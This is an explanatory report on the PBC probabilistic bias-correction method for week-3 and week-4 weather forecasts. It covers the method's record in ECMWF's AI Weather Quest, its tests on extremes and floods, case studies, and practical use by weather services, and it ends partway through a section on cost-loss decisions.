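AIFS-SUBS has smaller biases than the physics-based model, but PBC improved both by a similar amount. Smaller biases in the weather model itself may matter less because routine debiasing removes much of the average error anyway. The remaining errors include overconfidence and wrong frequencies of dry or unusually warm weeks, and a model can improve its daily weather maps without fixing these.

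Larger ensembles would reduce the need for correction more directly. Going from 100 members to 1,000 would cut the loss due to sampling noise from about 0.01 to 0.001. This handles noise better than PBC can, because it doesn't weaken the signal.

PBC would slightly worsen the forecasts of a very large, perfectly reliable ensemble that already used all the available information. The correct regression would give the model's forecast a weight of 1 and every other input a weight of 0, but estimating those weights from 20 years of data would add up to about 0.5% to the squared error and so lower the RPSS by up to 0.005. The gains in the table are four to eight times as large, so current models are still far from that ideal.

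## The AI Weather Quest competition

In the AI Weather Quest, teams submit forecasts weeks before the weather happens, and ECMWF scores them afterwards. This removes the doubt, present in any test on past years, about whether the developers' choices drew on weather they had already seen. The team behind PBC, competing as MicroEnsemble, won the first two seasons (September–November 2025 and December 2025–February 2026) but was not among the top scorers ECMWF named for the third (March–May 2026).

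### The rules

The competition opened on 14 August 2025, and its first year had four seasons of 13 weeks each. Every week, teams submit global maps of quintile probabilities for at least one of the three variables, for week 3 or week 4. A team may have up to ten members and enter up to three models, so it can submit at most 18 forecasts a week. ECMWF accepts almost any method that uses AI or statistics, including ones that correct another model's output.

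The first and last forecasts of the first season had the following dates:

| | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Submission week begins | 14 August 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
| Week 3 | 1–7 September | 24–30 November |
| Week 4 | 8–14 September | 1–7 December |
| Scores published | 19 September | 12 December |

ECMWF publishes maps of the submitted forecasts on the Monday after submissions open, two weeks before week 3 begins. Nobody can revise a forecast once the outcome becomes clearer.

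Each team's rank depends on its best model. The main ranking uses the average RPSS of the three variables, with separate rankings for week 3 and week 4. To appear in a season's final ranking, a team must submit forecasts from the same model in all 13 weeks. In the first year, teams could not skip a week, but they could email a missing forecast, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026).

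The requirement excluded most teams from the ranking by average score. In the first season, 13 of the 35 teams qualified, according to ECMWF, and in the second season, 18 of 37 did. The rankings for a single variable can include more teams, because a team needs a complete set of forecasts only for that variable.

ECMWF also scores dynamical models from six forecasting centres but does not rank them. The models are its own and those of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan, all with routine debiasing. A seventh benchmark, the multi-model ensemble, combines the six.

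### What live scoring adds

All entrants forecast the same weeks, and one outside organisation scores every forecast. This avoids the mismatched dates that complicated the comparison with FuXi-S2S. Because the forecasts are live, entrants also face practical problems that a retrospective test leaves out, such as late data, failed downloads and corrupted files, and a method that works only with clean, complete inputs will lose skill.

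The drawback is that a season is short. Weekly scores vary widely, as team Fahamu's results from the first season show. Its pressure scores for week 3 of the forecasts ranged from −0.13 to 0.20 over ten scored weeks, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the weeks were independent, an average over 13 of them would be uncertain by about

$$\frac{0.09}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.025 .$$

This uncertainty is as large as many of the differences between good models. Comparing two models over the same weeks reduces it, since an unusual week tends to affect both, but one season still cannot reliably separate models with similar scores. The nine-year test of PBC covers far more weather, while the competition guards better against hindsight.

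### How the team assembled MicroDuet

MicroEnsemble entered three models, the maximum allowed. StillLearning, named after the group's team in the earlier US contest, applies PBC to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Huracan is PoET, the neural network that corrects the same ensemble. MicroDuet, the most successful of the three, combines PBC-ECMWF with PBC-PoET, which is PoET's output corrected by PBC.

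For each variable and lead time, Guan and colleagues considered three ways to combine the two sets of probabilities:

$$F_{\text{MicroDuet}} = w\,F_{\text{PBC-ECMWF}} + (1-w)\,F_{\text{PBC-PoET}}, \qquad w \in \{0,\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ 1\} .$$

They chose the value of $w$ with the highest RPSS in 2024. The result was the same for both lead times:

| | Weight on PBC-ECMWF | Weight on PBC-PoET |
|---|---|---|
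| Temperature | ½ | ½ |
| Precipitation | 1 | 0 |
| Pressure | 0 | 1 |

MicroDuet therefore blends forecasts only for temperature. Its precipitation forecasts use only PBC and ECMWF's model, so their scores are a direct live test of PBC. Its pressure scores reflect both PoET and PBC, and the competition results do not show how much each contributed.

A choice based only on 2024 could have suited that year's weather better than the weather of later years, and all the competition's target weeks came later. The team had only three options for each target, which left little room to fit chance features of 2024. A finely tuned weight might have scored slightly better that year but worse afterwards.

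Wherever the two temperature forecasts disagree, their average has a lower squared error than the mean of their separate errors, as with PBC's own two corrections. If the two forecasts' cumulative probabilities differ by 0.10 at each of the four thresholds, the blend's RPSS is about 0.0125 higher than the average of their separate scores.

The team reported in questionnaires for ECMWF that it used between 64 and 256 graphics processors for one component, Huracan, and fewer than four for the other, StillLearning.

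### September–November 2025

MicroDuet placed first for all three variables at both lead times. It finished ahead of the other 34 teams, the six dynamical models, their multi-model ensemble and three versions of ECMWF's AI model. CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, came second in the average ranking for both week 3 and week 4.

MicroDuet's lead was clearest for precipitation, where it had an RPSS of 0.06–0.07 and all six debiased dynamical models scored below zero. The multi-model ensemble had positive skill, but Guan and colleagues report that MicroDuet scored twice as high in week 3 and three times as high in week 4, which puts the ensemble at roughly 0.03 and 0.02.

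Six models that each do worse than climatology can do better than climatology together, because they share a signal while part of their noise is independent. Suppose that the signal in each model's forecast raises its RPSS by 0.03 and its noise lowers it by 0.05. Each model then scores −0.02. If the noise is fully independent, averaging six models reduces its cost to a sixth, and the combined score is

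$$0.03 - \frac{0.05}{6} \approx 0.022 .$$

Real models share some of their errors, so averaging removes less noise than this.

MicroDuet's precipitation score is also close to PBC-ECMWF's average of about 0.07 in the retrospective test over 2016–2024. If hindsight had inflated the retrospective score much, the live score would probably have been lower. This is encouraging, though the live score covers only 13 weeks.

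PBC's advantage looks larger against the six centres than it would against other precipitation corrections. Routine debiasing had already lowered ECMWF's precipitation score in the nine-year test, and the competition uses the same scoring rule for dry places, where a forecast can gain skill without any information about the coming weather. Team LP entered a simple correction that avoids these problems and is therefore a harder standard to beat.

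### December 2025–February 2026

MicroEnsemble again came first at both lead times, this time in the ranking by average score. Guan and colleagues claim first place for each variable in the autumn, but not in this season. They write that MicroDuet was the only model to beat the multi-model ensemble for all three variables.

Six other teams also beat climatology on average, according to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026). In its press release, ECMWF (2026) described the ranking as "close at the top", with MicroEnsemble just ahead of LP. LP came second in week 3 and third in week 4, while ECMWF's AI team came third and fourth.

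The scores by variable that LP presented to ECMWF give these averages:

| Average RPSS over three variables | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Team LP | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| ECMWF's debiased model | 0.044 | 0.017 |

MicroDuet therefore scored above 0.067 in week 3 and above 0.035 in week 4. LP came close with a much simpler method. Lu Peng said in ECMWF's press release that LP's precipitation correction took fewer than 100 lines of additional code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. A team could thus get much of that winter's gain over debiased ECMWF without PBC or PoET. MicroDuet was more consistent across variables, whereas LP's pressure forecasts did worse than those from ECMWF's model.

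A team can also win the season without winning every week. One leaderboard in ECMWF's guide shows two CMAandFDU models in first and second place and StillLearning in third.

### The test over both seasons

Talib, who helps run the competition, and colleagues at ECMWF tested whether the best entries had really outperformed ECMWF's debiased model or had just been lucky. They used the 26 weekly scores from the two seasons and a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

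1. For each week, subtract ECMWF's score from the entry's score.
2. Rank the 26 differences by size from 1 to 26, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
3. Add up the ranks of the weeks in which the entry did worse.

The ranks add up to 351, so an entry with no real advantage or disadvantage would have a sum of about 175. If the weeks are independent, such an entry has a less than 5% chance of getting a sum at least as extreme as 98. An entry could do worse in half of the weeks and still pass if those 13 weeks had the smallest differences, because their ranks would add up to only 91.

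MicroDuet passed for all three variables at both lead times. Talib and colleagues found that the best purely data-driven entry and the best hybrid entry showed little significant improvement except for precipitation.

Guan and colleagues describe MicroDuet as the only submission to significantly beat debiased ECMWF on all six targets. The published comparison supports MicroDuet's advantage over ECMWF's model, but it covers only the leading entry in each of three categories (post-processing, data-driven and hybrid). It does not show whether another post-processing entry, such as MicroEnsemble's own StillLearning, would also have beaten ECMWF on all six.

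The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest, for two reasons. Slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperatures can favour the same model for many weeks in a row, so the 26 weeks are not fully independent. Talib and colleagues also picked the best entry in each category using the same weeks on which they tested it. Still, an entry with no real advantage would be unlikely to pass on all six targets, even though the targets are related.

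### March–May 2026 and later

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers for March–May 2026. SBUHybrid consists of two researchers at Stony Brook University in New York, whose model combines physics-based and AI methods, according to ECMWF's *SBUHybrid*. ECMWF's *MAM leaderboards are out!* reports that a European team called CLINT led for week 3 at the start of the season.

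MicroEnsemble wrote in its questionnaire for ECMWF that an issue with its input data that spring "caused sub-optimal forecasts to be submitted". This suggests that poor forecasts were one reason it was not among the top scorers. Missed submissions could also have kept it out of the final ranking, but the team does not mention any.

This kind of failure would not appear in a retrospective test with complete, checked data. It is weak evidence about whether PBC's correction is sound, but a forecasting service would have to detect such problems before issuing a forecast. The team has said it wants to make its system more robust to corrupted and missing data.

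The *Nature* paper covers only the first two seasons. It could have included the spring result, since ECMWF held the spring awards webinar on 18 June 2026 and the paper cites web pages accessed in July. Leaving that result out makes the live record look more consistent than it was.

The first year ended with the June–August season. ECMWF planned to present the latest rankings on 24 September 2026, with talks by CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, according to ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026). Teams invited to speak have not necessarily ranked highly. Fahamu ranked between 11th and 16th in its scored weeks but spoke at the first awards event because ECMWF wanted to highlight its skilful temperature and pressure forecasts.

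MicroEnsemble's own page about the contest, *AI Weather Quest*, lists only the autumn and winter wins. Both are well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that the team won the June–August season or the year as a whole.

CLINT takes a different approach from PBC and PoET. ECMWF's *CLINT* describes one model trained on a climate simulation of the years 0 to 1850, which provides far more examples than the modern weather record. The team uses this model's prediction to select members from ECMWF's calibrated ensemble. A second CLINT entry only calibrates ECMWF's forecasts against ERA5, without machine learning.

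### Independence and public checks

Two of the paper's authors, Joshua Talib and Jakob Schloer, work at ECMWF. Talib helps run the competition and analyses its results. Schloer leads ECMWF's AI team in the competition and helped write the analysis that found MicroDuet significantly better than ECMWF's model. Neither is among MicroEnsemble's ten listed members, and Schloer's team competed against MicroEnsemble.

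Members of MicroEnsemble have also served on the organisers' advisory board. The team's leader, Jonathan Weyn of Microsoft, commented as a board member in January 2026, and Soukayna Mouatadid attended the August meeting as a board member. Bo Lu, who co-leads CMAandFDU, and Nishadh Kalladath of team Fahamu were also on the board at that meeting.

These overlaps matter less because anyone can download the official observations, run the scoring scripts and check the rankings. ECMWF scores the forecasts internally with ERA5T but publishes all the scripts, according to its *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). It released the submitted forecasts for the first season on 15 December 2025 and those for the second on 16 March 2026.

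Rebuilding the observations independently is harder, as MicroEnsemble found, and ECMWF's review of the questionnaires lists it among the difficulties participants reported. Outsiders can therefore confirm the calculations more easily than the preparation of the weather data behind them.

### What ECMWF learned in the first year

A post-processing model, which corrects existing forecasts, won each of the first two seasons, although such models were a minority of the entries. Talib and colleagues classified 19 of the models fully scored over those seasons as purely data-driven, eight as post-processing and seven as hybrid, with four of unknown type. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI improved precipitation forecasts the most, while only post-processing improved temperature and pressure forecasts.

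Talib and colleagues found that the best AI entries had little advantage over ECMWF's dynamical model, except for precipitation and for MicroDuet. ECMWF's early results had looked more favourable to AI. In December 2025, it reported that AI models scored higher on average than dynamical models for every variable and lead time, with large gains in the tropics. That comparison averaged each group's scores, and several centres' dynamical models are much weaker than ECMWF's.

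The number of models that beat climatology also grew. In the average ranking, five models had positive skill at both lead times in the autumn, and seven did in the winter. ECMWF attributed the growth within the autumn season to model development. Three models that took part throughout had stable scores, which suggested that the weather had not become easier to predict. Talib and colleagues later suggested that teams were still improving their systems.

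In August 2026, ECMWF looked separately at the models that had taken part in at least 80% of the competition's weeks, after a board member asked how much of the progress came from new participants. The number of these models with positive skill had stayed fairly stable, and most of the increase came from new models.

Established models may still have improved, since a model that goes from 0.03 to 0.06 was already above zero and doesn't change the count. A new model may also come from an existing team that replaced its old one. Still, ECMWF's analysis gives little evidence that repeated live scoring led most participants to improve their models. Skill also depended on the weather, and was particularly high during a recent event in the El Niño cycle and during heatwaves outside the tropics.

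The advisory board had asked for a warning against judging a model by a single score. ECMWF's draft text notes that a global average does not show how well a model performs in a particular region or for a particular use. It adds that AI models may not keep different variables physically consistent, which the RPSS does not test because it scores each variable separately.

The second year addresses some of these limits. After a transition season from September to November 2026, ECMWF will add regional scores and label entries by model type. It will keep the original three variables and the global score. Teams can also forecast the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation and the number of days with tropical storms. The benchmarks will also include a combined forecast from the data-driven entries. More than 80 teams have taken part since the launch, according to ECMWF.

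## Extreme weather and floods

The competition scores forecasts over fifths of the historical range, and about ten weeks a year fall in the warmest fifth. Weather that does serious damage is rarer, so Guan and colleagues also tested PBC on the most extreme 5% of weeks at each end of the range and found that it again improved on debiased ECMWF. They also scored rainfall forecasts on the dates of known floods, but evidence from these dates is weaker.

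### Twenty bins instead of five

PBC works with any number of bins, so it needs little change to handle rarer events. Guan and colleagues divide the historical range into 20 bins instead of five, each covering 5%, and retrain the correction. An extreme high is a week above the 95th percentile for its place and date, and an extreme low is a week below the 5th. Each place has two or three of each in a normal year, so these extremes are unusual but not necessarily disasters.

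Rare events leave less to learn from. Of the roughly 1,040 separate weeks in 20 years, only about 52 lie above the 95th percentile at a given place. Debias++ has fewer still, because it uses only weeks near the target's calendar date. Its narrowest window holds about 80 separate weeks, of which four should be extreme. Chance makes the frequency in that window uncertain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{80}} \approx 0.024 ,$$

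or half of the 5% that it has to estimate. The widest window reduces this to about 0.015.

The thresholds are uncertain too. Each comes from 100 past values, taken from five overlapping weeks in each of 20 years, so a single cold spell can produce several of the five lowest values. If the 100 values carry as much information as 20 to 40 independent ones, the true chance of crossing a nominal 5% threshold typically differs from 5% by 3 to 5 percentage points. The same thresholds apply to all forecasts, so this error mainly adds noise to the scores.

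### Why a good forecast may say only 10 or 15%

At this range, most of the variation from week to week is unpredictable. Suppose that weekly temperatures follow a bell curve and that the best possible forecast has a correlation of $r = 0.4$ with the outcome. This corresponds to an RPSS of about 0.09, close to PBC's temperature score in week 4. The chance of a week above the 95th percentile is then

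$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645 - r s}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, 1.645 is the 95th percentile in standard deviations, and $s$ is the strength of the predictable signal, measured in its own standard deviations.

| Signal strength $s$ | Share of weeks with a stronger signal | Chance of extreme heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 16% | 9% |
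| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 31% |

This ideal forecast gives extreme heat more than a 10% chance in about one week in eight, more than 15% in about one week in 25, and more than 50% in only about one week in 50,000. A model that regularly gave extreme heat a 50% chance four weeks ahead would almost certainly be overconfident.

At this range, even a 15% chance of extreme heat is therefore a fairly strong signal.

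### Scores for 2016–2024

Over the nine test years, debiased ECMWF forecasts had a Brier skill score of about 0.07 for extreme heat and 0.05 for extreme high pressure. Guan and colleagues report that probabilistic bias correction raised these scores by 51% and 39%, to about 0.11 and 0.07.

The gain for heat can be illustrated with a reliable forecast that marks a quarter of all weeks as risky. Such a forecast would score 0.07 if it gave those weeks a 15% chance of extreme heat and the other weeks a 1.7% chance. To match PBC's score, those chances would need to be about 17% and 0.9%. The share of hot extremes that fall in the risky weeks would then rise from 75% to about 86%.

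PBC also improved forecasts of rain and of extreme lows. The April 2026 preprint used a looser definition of extreme, which included everything in the lowest and highest fifths. For highs and lows combined, the week 4 gains over debiased ECMWF were 44–54% for temperature, 35–95% for pressure and over 100% for precipitation. The precipitation percentage is a poor measure of the size of the improvement because the debiased ECMWF score was near zero.

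With the stricter 5% definition, Guan and colleagues report week-4 gains in 96% of grid cells for precipitation, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature. The temperature figure is lower than the 91–92% in the five-bin test. Scores for single cells are also noisier here, because the 939 test dates contain only about 47 extremes of each kind per cell, and many of those overlap.

Scores for dry extremes need the same caution as the RPSS for precipitation. Where at least 5% of weeks have no rain, the 5th percentile is zero, and no week can fall below it. If half of the scored cells were like this, a forecast could reach a BSS of 0.05 just by giving dry extremes zero probability in those cells. Wet extremes don't have this problem because the test leaves out places where the upper threshold is zero, so their scores are a cleaner measure of skill.

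As with the RPSS for temperature, some of the skill for extreme heat may come from tracking the warming trend. If 10% of weeks are now above the old 95th percentile, a constant forecast of 10% has a BSS of about 0.027. For extreme cold, a fall from 5% to 3% of weeks would give a constant forecast of 3% a BSS of only about 0.014.

Cohen told Lapointe that earlier correction schemes "actually made forecasts of extreme weather worse". This is plausible for rain, since routine debiasing lowered ECMWF's overall precipitation score. But it doesn't hold for temperature and pressure in the preprint's test, where raw forecasts of the highest and lowest fifths did worse than climatology and debiased forecasts did better.

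### How the flood test works

The flood test uses the catalogue of the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a service of the United Nations and the European Commission that rates disasters as green, orange or red. Guan and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Take every flood in the catalogue from 1 January 2016 to 29 May 2026, with its starting date and central point.
2. Keep the floods that began on a date for which ECMWF had a forecast week. This left 2,435 floods for week 3 and 2,428 for week 4.
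3. Draw a box around each flood that extends 10° from its centre in every direction.
4. Score the forecast chance of rainfall above the 95th percentile in the grid cells of the box, for the seven days from the starting date.

Across all these floods, PBC's skill was 76–92% higher than raw ECMWF's. For the 88 severe floods (rated orange or red), it was 86–150% higher. Raw ECMWF is a suitable baseline here because it predicted rain better than the debiased forecasts did in the nine-year test.

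The test in the preprint covered fewer floods, all from 2022–2024, and defined heavy rain as the wettest fifth rather than the wettest 5% used in the later version. In that test, raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts often did worse than climatology, while PBC had positive skill in each of the three years.

Most floods in the sample are recent, because only floods that began on a Monday or Friday were eligible until July 2023, when floods that began on any day became eligible. If the catalogue lists floods at a steady rate, more than half of the floods in the test date from the last three years.

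The significance test for floods is also less strict than the others in the paper. Guan and colleagues resampled floods one at a time rather than in blocks of neighbouring dates. One spell of monsoon rain can cause several floods within days, and their boxes largely overlap. The roughly 2,430 floods are therefore not all independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

### What the flood test does not measure

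The test evaluates forecasts of heavy rain over a large region. At the equator, a box of 20° by 20° covers about 4.9 million km², one and a half times the area of India. A flood may affect only a few of the box's roughly 170 grid cells, so most of the score can come from places that did not flood.

The scored week may begin too late to include the rain that caused a flood, because a large river can flood days or weeks after the rain falls. Floods also depend on snowmelt, wet soil, dams and drainage, none of which PBC forecasts.

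A larger problem is that the test includes only the dates of known floods, which nobody can know four weeks ahead. Scoring only these dates rewards forecasts that lean towards heavy rain, whether or not they predict more rain for flood weeks than for other weeks.

Take a useless forecast that gives every place a 15% chance of extreme rain every week. If extreme rain falls in 15% of the cells around floods, this forecast has a BSS of about 0.07 in the flood test:

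$$1 - \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{0.15 \times 0.85 + (0.15 - 0.05)^2} \approx 0.07 .$$

Over all weeks, extreme rain falls only 5% of the time, and the same forecast scores

$$1 - \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + (0.15 - 0.05)^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx -0.21 .$$

PBC also improved on ECMWF when scored on every date, so it is not a forecast of this kind, but the flood test alone could not have ruled that out. The test shows that PBC's rainfall probabilities were better than ECMWF's in regions and weeks with floods, but not how many floods a warning system based on PBC would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

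To test flood warnings, one would choose a probability at which to warn, apply it to every week and river basin, and count hits, misses and false alarms.

### The cold outbreak of December 2025

Guan and colleagues illustrate their results with one event. On 20 November 2025, MicroEnsemble submitted MicroDuet's week 4 temperature forecast for 15–21 December. According to the paper, this forecast predicted a cold outbreak in the eastern United States that the debiased ECMWF forecast missed.

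Cohen publicized the prediction before the event. In late November, he told *USA Today* that the cold of early December was only the appetizer and "the main course will be in mid-December", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Winter is coming*.

Severe cold arrived, but much of it came before the target week. *Cold spell occuring from December 12 2025 to December 16 2025*, an entry in the Japanese research agency JAMSTEC's database of extremes, describes a cold spell centred on Wisconsin. Three of its five days fell before 15 December. In the week of 8–14 December, much of the upper Midwest was at least 10 °F (5.6 °C) below normal, according to the Midwestern Regional Climate Center's *Weekly Summary* (2025).

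The US Department of Agriculture's report for 14–20 December, USDA's *Weekly Weather and Crop Bulletin* (2025), describes a week of two halves. On 14 December, the temperature fell to a record −20 °C for the date in Indianapolis and −18 °C in Cincinnati. By 19 December, Burlington, Vermont, had a record high of 17 °C. Averaged over the week, the cold was moderate:

| City | Difference from normal, 14–20 December |
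|---|---|
| Cleveland | −4 °C |
| Washington | −3 °C |
| Philadelphia | −2 °C |
| Boston | −1 °C |
| Atlanta | −1 °C |
| Burlington, Vermont | +1 °C |

These averages include the bitterly cold Sunday before the target week began. If weekly temperatures in December typically vary by 3.5 °C around normal, a week falls in the coldest fifth when it is about 3 °C below normal, and in the coldest 5% when it is nearly 6 °C below. By that standard, a forecast that favoured the coldest fifth was right around Cleveland and Washington but not in New England. The word "extreme" fits the daily records better than the weekly average, which is what MicroDuet forecasts.

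Farther west, the target week was warmer than normal in most of the High Plains but cooler than normal in eastern North Dakota, according to Nippert (2025) in *Weekly Update*.

ECMWF's model forecast the event poorly even at shorter range. *Models Missed Signals for a Cold December… Or Did They?* (Burg, 2025) compares forecasts of the upper-air pattern for 15 December. On 2 December, the ensembles from ECMWF and the United States still pointed to warmth in the East, but by 8 December both pointed to cold. Burg works for WindBorne, whose own model did better, but the comparison supports the claim that the cold was hard to foresee.

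By early December, all the AI forecasts followed by the commercial forecaster Climate Impact Company also showed cold to very cold weather for week 3 across most of the eastern half of the country, according to its *U.S. Week 2-4 Forecasts Stay Cold North Although Less Intense* (2025). MicroDuet's forecast, however, was about 12 days older.

The source of MicroDuet's signal is less clear. MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* describes the winning model as combining machine learning with the Arctic indicators that Cohen has studied for decades, such as October snow cover in Siberia. The published method does not use such indicators, and both halves of MicroDuet's temperature forecast start from the same ECMWF ensemble. Cohen's public statements may have drawn on Arctic indicators as well as on MicroDuet.

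The cold signal could therefore have come from patterns that PoET detected in the ensemble, from recent observed weather, or from a correction that PBC makes every year. If ECMWF's model usually runs too warm in the eastern United States in December, PBC will shift its December forecasts there towards cold. Comparing the map with PBC's forecasts for the same week in other years would show how unusual the cold signal was.

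### The snowstorm of January 2026

In late January 2026, a storm cut power to hundreds of thousands of people across the South and left more than a foot of snow in parts of the Midwest and Northeast, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *How the polar vortex and warm ocean intensified a major U.S. winter* (2026). MicroEnsemble presented the storm as a case study in ECMWF's *Enhancing sub-seasonal predictions with AI/ML*, the slides from the winter awards webinar.

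The maps show the forecast chance that the week of 19–25 January would be in the wettest fifth, next to the observed outcome. The forecasts are for total precipitation, so they do not distinguish snow from rain, and a week in the wettest fifth is far more common than a crippling snowstorm. The maps compare MicroDuet with AIFSgaia, one of ECMWF's AI entries. MicroDuet's precipitation forecast is ECMWF's physics-based forecast corrected by PBC, and because the maps do not include the uncorrected version, they do not show whether the correction improved it.

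ECMWF did its own case studies of three cold spells that month: in Europe on 5–11 January, across Eurasia on 12–18 January, and in North America on 19–25 January. It singled out its AI model AIFShera, which scored relatively well in all three but was not the season's overall winner. The award was for purely data-driven models, so it doesn't mean that MicroDuet did badly.

Vox's *Why forecasters struggled to see this extreme winter storm coming* credits Cohen with warning from November that extreme cold would reach the United States "in the coming months". That warning is too vague to test, because some part of the country has extreme cold in most winters. Cohen also told Vox that cold waves always end up colder than the models first predict. But even an unbiased forecast would look too mild if judged only on weeks that turned out extreme, which is the same selection problem as in the flood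 test.

### Why one success cannot validate a probability

Suppose MicroDuet gave the coldest fifth a 35% chance in some region and ECMWF gave it 15%. If the week then falls in the coldest fifth, that outcome was $0.35/0.15$, or 2.3, times as likely under MicroDuet's forecast. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give MicroDuet's about a 70% chance of being right. The outcome doesn't refute either forecast, since events with a 15% chance are common.

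The evidence is weaker still when someone picks the case afterwards. If a forecaster with no skill warned of extreme cold 26 times, in independent cases with a 5% chance each, at least one warning would come true with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 74\% .$$

The team's conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, says that its model "successfully predicted" extreme winter events in the eastern United States and Europe, and that the team shared the forecasts on social media at the time. Sharing them early means the forecasts weren't made with hindsight, but the team could still have chosen which ones to present after seeing the outcomes.

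Misses are harder to find because the team's published case studies are all successes. The clearest known failure is the team's poor forecasts in the spring of 2026, not a single missed event. A fair test would be to take every week and region in which MicroDuet gave an outer fifth at least a 35% chance, and check whether that fifth occurred about as often as forecast. Anyone can do this for the first two seasons with the forecasts that ECMWF has released.

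## The open-source release and its uses in planning

Anyone can test PBC on their own region because Guan and colleagues have put the code for the method and their experiments on GitHub. They also archived a copy on Zenodo, a research repository, so that people can still reproduce the results if the code later changes. They call the code open source, but they do not name the licence in the paper, so a company would need to check the terms before building PBC into a product.

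### The other code and the data

The code for PoET is also on GitHub, where ECMWF's *PoET* describes it as the official implementation of the original network, which corrected medium-range forecasts. Guan and colleagues enlarged the network for weeks 3 and 4 and trained it on weekly averages, so anyone rebuilding MicroDuet may have to repeat that work.

The training code for AIFS-SUBS is part of Anemoi, a software framework for AI weather models. Weather services can use Anemoi to train models on their own data, and its Apache License allows commercial use and modification. ECMWF developed the framework with several European national weather services to help bring AI models from research into daily operation, according to ECMWF's *Anemoi*. PBC's code is separate, so a service that uses Anemoi would still have to connect the two.

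The data for the main tests are also public:

- ERA5 is in the Climate Data Store of the European Union's Copernicus programme.
- ECMWF's past forecasts and hindcasts are in the database of the Subseasonal to Seasonal (S2S) Prediction Project, along with those of the other five centres whose models served as benchmarks in the AI Weather Quest.
- The developers of FuXi-S2S have published its forecasts and hindcasts.
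- GDACS offers its flood records through a public interface.

Outside researchers could use the code and these data to run checks that Guan and colleagues did not publish, such as a precipitation score that excludes places with many dry weeks.

### What a weather service needs

To run PBC, a service needs the current ensemble forecast, about 20 years of hindcasts from the same model, and observations for the same past weeks. It also needs observations for the last full week before the issue date and for one that began 18 days earlier (for week 3 forecasts) or 25 days earlier (for week 4). A service that publishes quintile probabilities already uses the forecasts and hindcasts and would only have to add the observations, so for it PBC is nearly the "drop-in replacement" for routine debiasing that Guan and colleagues describe. A service that feeds ensemble members into a river or crop model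 can't simply swap in PBC, because such a model needs a sequence of daily weather and PBC produces only probabilities for a whole week.

Guan and colleagues give no running times or hardware requirements for PBC, but they describe it as lightweight and retrain it every day. The closest figure is the team's report of using fewer than four graphics processors for StillLearning.

Even this is probably more than the correction itself needs. Two start dates a week for 20 years give about 2,080 past forecasts. Fitting the five weights of Persistence++ to that many examples takes about 52,000 multiplications for each grid cell and threshold. For a global pressure forecast, with 29,000 cells and four thresholds, the total is roughly 6 billion, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Reading and preparing the data probably takes longer.

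The amount of data is manageable too. Guan and colleagues downloaded forecasts that were already weekly averages or totals, so the 220 hindcast runs for one start date take up about 26 MB for each variable and lead time. A year with two start dates a week comes to about 16 GB for all six targets.

### The cost of the model behind the correction

The model that PBC corrects takes far more computation than PBC itself. ECMWF's ensemble simulates 46 days of global weather 101 times for each forecast, and each hindcast date requires another 220 runs. A service that downloads ECMWF's output does not have to do these runs itself. A centre correcting its own model must produce both the forecasts and the hindcasts, though it may already have the hindcasts for routine debiasing.

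The correction's low resource needs therefore mainly help those who already have access to a good model and its past forecasts. For a small service, the choice of model may matter more than the resources PBC requires. In the US test of ABC, several weaker models came close to ECMWF's after correction, so a service without ECMWF's data could still try the method on another centre's forecasts from the S2S database.

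### Obstacles to daily use

MicroEnsemble had to work weekends because ECMWF's forecasts reached it late. ECMWF found no other team that mentioned weekend work, but its questionnaire asked about model development, so others may have had the same problem. A three-day delay uses up a sixth of the 18 days between the issue date and the start of week 3. ECMWF itself, or a national service that receives its output directly, could probably avoid most of this delay.

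The group has had problems with missing data before. According to Microsoft's *Predicting the ‘holy grail’ of climate forecasting*, Mackey and his teammates opened their data source the day before a deadline in the Subseasonal Forecast Rodeo and found it empty. An operational service would need automatic checks and a fallback, such as the debiased forecast or climatology, when an input is missing or damaged.

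Skilled staff may be harder to find than computing power. ECMWF (2026) describes MicroEnsemble as a team with strengths in meteorology, engineering, statistics and AI, a combination that a small weather service may not have. Other participants in the competition reported difficulty automating their forecasts, converting data between grids and managing software packages. Limited computing power was also a common complaint, though it would affect PBC less than a large neural network.

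Many services also have little use for a global forecast. ECMWF's advisory board noted that some smaller national services focus on local forecasting and that some centres produce no subseasonal forecasts. PBC suits local use fairly well because it fits each grid cell separately. Kenya covers only about 20 cells, and a service there could correct the forecast for those alone.

Twenty cells give little local detail, however, because each may contain both highlands and dry lowlands. Guan and colleagues say that PBC can work on any grid and learn from observations other than ERA5, so a service could train it on long rain-gauge records. They tested it only on the coarse grid, and its skill could differ at a single gauge.

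A service may not need to run PBC itself. In the second year of the AI Weather Quest, ECMWF plans to release the submitted forecasts as soon as each submission window closes, partly so that institutions outside the competition can use them. If MicroEnsemble keeps entering MicroDuet, other services could download its probabilities about two weeks before week 3 begins. They would get only the competition's five bins and three variables, and would depend on a team that has no obligation to continue.

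### When a small gain in skill is worth money

A probability becomes useful when it changes a decision. The standard way to analyse this is the cost-loss rule. Suppose that protecting against an event costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ if the event happens. With a probability $p$, the expected loss without protection is $pL$, so protecting pays on average when

$$pL > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{L} .$$

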